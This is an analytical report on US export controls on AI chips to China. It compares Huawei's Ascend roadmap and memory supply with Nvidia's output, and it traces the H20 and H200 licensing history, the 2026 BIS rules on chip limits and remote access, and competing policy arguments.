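Nvidia's lead is far larger in total compute produced, and whether that lead is growing or shrinking depends on what one assumes about memory. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, but its total compute still falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2%. He assumes all 4 million are 950s. If half were 960DTs, Huawei's compute would be 50% higher, or about 3% of Nvidia's.

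Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in compute would fall from roughly 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would drop from 73 times to 11 as China's memory makers expand quickly, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's.

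These figures leave out stockpiled and smuggled memory, which is why Huawei's actual share in 2026 is nearer 4%. That share could therefore fall for a while even as Chinese memory production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, enough for Huawei to make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

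### Stacking logic: LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past its manufacturing limits with LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on another. Jiemian News' *Huawei executive introduces "Tau Law" at semiconductor forum in Shanghai* (2026) reported that He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented it in May 2026 as part of a principle she called the "Tau Law". Tau stands for the time a system spends moving and processing data. The law is a design goal of cutting that time at every level, from the wires inside a chip to the links between racks.

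LogicFolding splits a circuit between two layers and joins them face to face. The transistors stay the same size, but a given footprint holds more of them. Short vertical connections replace some of the long wires across the die, which can let the chip run faster if they shorten its slowest path. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that refresh a signal, which saves area and power.

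Splitting a circuit across two stacked dies requires very dense connections between them. The solder bumps used in HBM stacks are too large and too far apart, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on one die directly against copper pads on the other. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines.

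Huawei uses the technique in the Kirin 9050 processor of its Mate 90 Pro Max phone, according to Kiến Thức. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than in its 2025 phone chip, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The chip folds only part of its circuitry.

In Epoch AI's timeline, LogicFolding reaches the Ascend line only in 2030, with a chip called the 990. Huawei will first refine the process on three more generations of phone chips, mostly because of yield and heat. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Kirin phone chip, so if a factory bonded two such dies without testing them, both would work in 49% of stacks. At the same defect rate, both would work in about 12% of stacks for dies the size of the Ascend 950's and about 1% for the largest printable dies, not counting bonding failures. Testing dies first would avoid much of the loss, but half of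 a split circuit is harder to test than a whole one.

Larger chips are also harder to cool when stacked. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, and heat from one layer of a stack has to escape through or around the other. Power has to reach both layers, and large dies warp more, which makes their pads harder to align. Huawei can also practise on tens of millions of phone chips a year, many times its output of Ascends.

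Going beyond two layers is harder still. Huawei plans to raise the transistor density of its phone chips from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then to 400 million in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of its current transistors could hold at most about 310 million per square millimetre, so reaching 400 million would require denser layers, a third layer or both. A third layer needs more vertical connections through the silicon. US controls partly cover only a few of the machines used in the stacking process, including those that etch and fill these connections.

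LogicFolding would also do little for Huawei's total output. A two-layer chip uses up to twice the silicon, so it puts more compute in each package without getting more transistors out of each wafer. It would help most if wafers became plentiful and chip speed became the main limit, which Epoch AI expects to begin by 2028.

Nvidia plans to stack layers of logic before Huawei does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Feynman, with two layers of 1.6 nm transistors, will have the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028. Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year with a single layer, would have about 137 million. If the Ascend 990 matches the transistor density of Huawei's phone chips in 2030, it will have less than 60% of the density estimated for Feynman in 2028.

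## What has become of the A100-level limit?

The limit of 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP) still stands. Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell China data-centre chips above it. In April 2025 the US government also began requiring licences for an Nvidia chip with half that TPP, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for chips with up to four times the limit.

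### The H20 and its memory

The H20, the weakened H200 that Nvidia built for China, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before each sale. Dividing that TPP by the H100's 814 square millimetres of logic gives a performance density of 2.9, which is also below the notification threshold of 3.2.

BIS's limit didn't cover memory, so Nvidia barely reduced it in its chips for China. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more of both than the H100, which Nvidia couldn't sell in China.

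Running a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, the H20 can generate about 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 for the H100. It stays ahead up to about 44 users, when its slow arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In prefill, when the chip processes the prompt, the H20 handles only about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with 14,100 for the H100. The export limit therefore worked as BIS intended for training and for processing long prompts, but it barely restricted chips used mainly to generate answers for small batches of users.

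Chinese companies began to need that second kind of chip in early 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it spends much of its time in decode. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The commentary puts Nvidia's 2024 H20 revenue from China at $12 billion to $15 billion.

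In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. Brookings presents the requirement as a response to DeepSeek. Nvidia told investors that it also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, which is consistent with that explanation. By December 2025, McGuire was describing memory bandwidth as a second control parameter alongside TPP.

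About three months after it began requiring licences for the H20, the Commerce Department said it would grant them after all. In August President Trump called the chip "obsolete". By then Chinese authorities had raised security objections and were telling companies not to buy it. Brookings says Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal and stopped making them.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

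On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth. McGuire pointed out that it also has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China.

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January with the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming it will deny them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These limits are just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit.

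The bandwidth limit covers all of a chip's memory, whether inside the package or on the circuit board, so a designer can't comply by moving memory off the package.

The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Its shipments to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what it has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States. (BIS's introduction counts units and the regulation itself counts TPP, which comes to the same thing for a single product.)
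- The exports can't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- A laboratory based in the United States, with no stake in the deal, has to test samples from each shipment there.
- The buyer has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

The volume cap makes another chip like the H20 almost impossible. It limits a chip's sales in China to half of its American sales, and a chip made only for China would have no American sales.

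The cap also rules out the scenario that most worried McGuire, in which Nvidia ships 3 million H200s to China in 2026, because Nvidia would need to have sold 6 million in the United States. Nvidia made roughly 3 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100, H200 and H20) for customers everywhere in 2024 and 2025, according to production figures McGuire cites. Even if all of them had been H200s for American buyers, the cap would have been about 1.6 million, plus half of any American sales in 2026.

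The government collects the 25% charge as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States. The charge isn't in the BIS rule, although some press reports put it there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States because of the tariff. The BIS rule had the same effect, since it requires testing in the United States and applies the easier review only to exports from there.

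### Few chips arrived

Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data that a House committee published in November 2026 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Bloomberg). Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

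If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026, 0.88 million H100-equivalents.

The committee noted that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military, according to Business Today. That matches the 272,000 chips approved for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which make up 31% of the total. But only Tencent, with 17% of the total, was on the list when BIS approved the sales.

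Beijing then kept most of the chips out. By mid-May, no H200 had reached a Chinese buyer, though the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy them. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

In August ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries of H200s, under import licences that Beijing also grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

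Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of the company's revenue. According to Financial Express (2026), the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products and Nvidia gave no breakdown, though Bloomberg described it as H200 sales.

At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which would add at most 30,000 chips. Together, these chips would provide about an eighth as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output.

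Reuters, as quoted by Financial Express, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same assumed price, they would have cost about $18 billion, but Nvidia had booked little more than $3 billion in revenue in the two quarters. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the reported number is too high. In the same report, Reuters said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits the revenue much better.

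On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of several relationships, including one with a Chinese executive who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He denies that the relationship compromised national security. Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

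### A second limit, on rented chips

The A100-level limit covers chips that cross a border, but a Chinese company can also rent time on chips that stay in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS asked for advice on this in 2023 but then took no action. In May 2025 the Trump administration also declined to enforce a Biden-era rule that would have required licences worldwide. Data centres in Singapore and neighbouring countries kept buying Nvidia's newest chips without a licence and renting them to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

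BIS began to close this route in 2026. In May its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too, as they have since November 2023. On 16 November BIS released a rule on renting, which took effect three days later.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale. Operators already renting out chips on that scale have 90 days to get a licence, and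 the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is about 2,400 A100s, or about 760 H100s. That is more than twice the computing power Meta used to train OPT-175B in 2022, but a single rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 10 million TPP by Nvidia's training figure and 14 million by its inference figure. BIS normally counts the highest speed a maker claims, so one rack could be over the threshold. Like the 2022 limit, this one will become stricter each time Nvidia releases a faster chip.

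BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting computing power to a customer was not an export, so the export rules didn't apply. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes both facts, as well as BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

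Smuggling has added to the pressure for tighter rules. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, roughly equal to Nvidia's licensed sales there in its best quarter under the H200 policy. BIS has also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Huang told House members on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

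The same day, Huang acknowledged under oath that chips had been diverted to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a statement that Huang now agreed that these included Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). But WXXI News reported Meeks as saying that Huang spoke of American chips and did not specifically name Nvidia's. Congress may add the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are, to the annual defence bill in December. Nvidia has built optional software for this but opposes making it compulsory.

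### The old limit beside Chinese chips

In 2022 the A100 was faster than any chip Huawei could sell in quantity. The table applies the US limits to Chinese chips as if an American company wanted to export them.

| Chip | TPP | TPP ÷ 4,800 | Memory bandwidth | Within the January 2026 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 TB/s | yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2.0 TB/s | yes |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,752 | 1.8 | 4.0 TB/s | yes |
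| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 2.5 | 3.2 TB/s | yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 4.8 TB/s | yes |
| Ascend 960DT, due early 2027 | 16,000 | 3.3 | 9.6 TB/s | no, too much bandwidth |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 4.4 | 6.0 TB/s | yes |
| Ascend 960PR, due autumn 2027 | 32,000 | 6.7 | 2.4 TB/s | no, too much TPP |
| B300 | 54,000 | 11 | 8.0 TB/s | no, too much of both |

Both of Huawei's current chips are well above the 2022 limit, and Baidu's P800, with a TPP of about 5,500, is above it too. The limit therefore no longer keeps China from having chips this powerful. But Chinese factories can't make enough of them, and a company that has to wait a year for an Ascend would gladly buy an A100, so the limit still reduces the number of chips China has.

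If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, the newer ceiling will be out of date almost as quickly. The 960DT would pass it on memory bandwidth little more than a year after BIS set it, and the 960PR would pass it on TPP a few months later.

### Keeping the limit fixed

McGuire wants to keep the limit where it was, so that American chips pull further ahead of what China can buy. He bases his argument on the gap between the two countries' best chips and the gap in their total output.

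His forecast that the first gap would reach a factor of seventeen looks poor now that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward. His high estimate of Huawei's output has proved much more accurate.

McGuire's argument depends on the output gap, because Huawei makes so little that imports can greatly increase China's supply. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Split among four companies, they would let each one build a data centre nearly three times the size of xAI's Colossus.

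His figures are weaker evidence on whether selling chips would help or hurt Huawei. Huawei is short of advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory, which Washington controls under separate rules, and selling H200s wouldn't loosen those rules. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that export controls were crucial to the American lead, he was talking about chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

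McGuire's case would weaken if Huawei's total compute rose quickly relative to Nvidia's, say to a fifth of it, because each imported chip would then matter less. It would also weaken if H200s replaced Ascends that Huawei would otherwise have sold, since China's total compute would then hardly grow.

He thought that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China was then offered better chips, but spent eight months refusing those as well. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but its conduct looks more like a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers.

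### Moving it with technology

Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 decision in a press release on the ground that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). For this argument, the relevant gap is between what Nvidia sells to China and what it sells at home. Rubin has 8.8 times the H200's TPP and 4.6 times its memory bandwidth, so American customers keep a large advantage per chip.

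This is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, which would have allowed exports of Hopper chips at about the time Rubin arrived. But BIS's rule sets new fixed limits, and Kessler hasn't said what would make BIS raise them. If BIS followed Nvidia's generations, Blackwell would become exportable when Feynman ships, in 2028. If it wanted American chips to stay competitive with Huawei's, it would have to raise the limits in 2027.

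A per-chip gap also doesn't account for quantity. A Chinese company with nine H200s can do about as much arithmetic as an American one with a single Rubin chip. The volume cap limits how many chips China can buy, but BIS tied it to American sales of the same product, which are unrelated to China's computing power. The strongest evidence against Kessler would be a Chinese laboratory using licensed chips to train a model that matches the leading American ones, or licensed chips turning up in military use despite the checks.

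Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues instead that a ban pushes China to build up its own chip industry, while sales make Chinese developers depend on American technology. His written statement to Congress accepted that national security must set the boundaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so he has an obvious interest in selling there, but his argument could still be right.

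Huang's argument assumes the gap in real use is small enough for Chinese customers to switch. DeepSeek's results on the 950DT support this, at least for inference. So does the fact that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips after the November rule.

Nvidia's sales make China dependent on its chips only if they replace sales of Chinese ones. Huawei couldn't meet demand for its Ascends even in the autumn of 2026, when Nvidia's licensed sales were at their highest. During such a shortage, an H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagreed with Huang in January, writing that chip sales would boost China's domestic chip industry.

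Huang's prediction could still come true once Chinese chips are plentiful. The sign would be Chinese buyers cancelling Ascend orders because they could get Nvidia chips. If they kept buying every Ascend available, whatever Nvidia chips Washington allowed, the argument would fail.

### Treating the market as lost

Brookings argued in June 2026 that the choice of limit hardly matters any more for sales in China, because Beijing won't let American chips back in. It compared this with how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years, even though doing so hurt its own shops, until China UnionPay was as good. Brookings also thinks Beijing learned from the H20 that Washington could withdraw permission to sell a chip at any time.

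This position also depends on the gap in use, but it requires less of Chinese chips than Nvidia's position does. They don't have to match Nvidia's chips, only be good enough for Beijing to accept the drawbacks of waiting. Brookings cites DeepSeek's V4, which runs on Ascend, and Huawei's LogicFolding, though LogicFolding is probably years away from being used in any Ascend chip.

The article's claim that American companies had "exactly zero market share" was too strong. It may have been true of new licensed sales that month, but Nvidia had been China's largest supplier in 2025, and the first H200s arrived two months after the article. The applications for 3.4 million chips also show that Chinese companies still wanted them. American companies have lost Beijing's permission, but Beijing has already relaxed its position once.

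Brookings was probably also wrong to call Chinese use of offshore data centres marginal, because losing that supply led Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to rework their 2027 budgets.

Brookings has done better on Beijing's motives. Within four months of the first deliveries, Nvidia had stopped shipping chips that Washington had approved, and BIS had restricted the offshore alternative. A Chinese official who had argued in 2025 that American supply was unreliable could easily have made the same case in December 2026. The chips in Hong Kong are the best remaining test. Brookings was right if Beijing leaves them idle for as long as the shortage of Ascends lasts, but if it admits them in large numbers during the shortage, the Chinese market was never lost.
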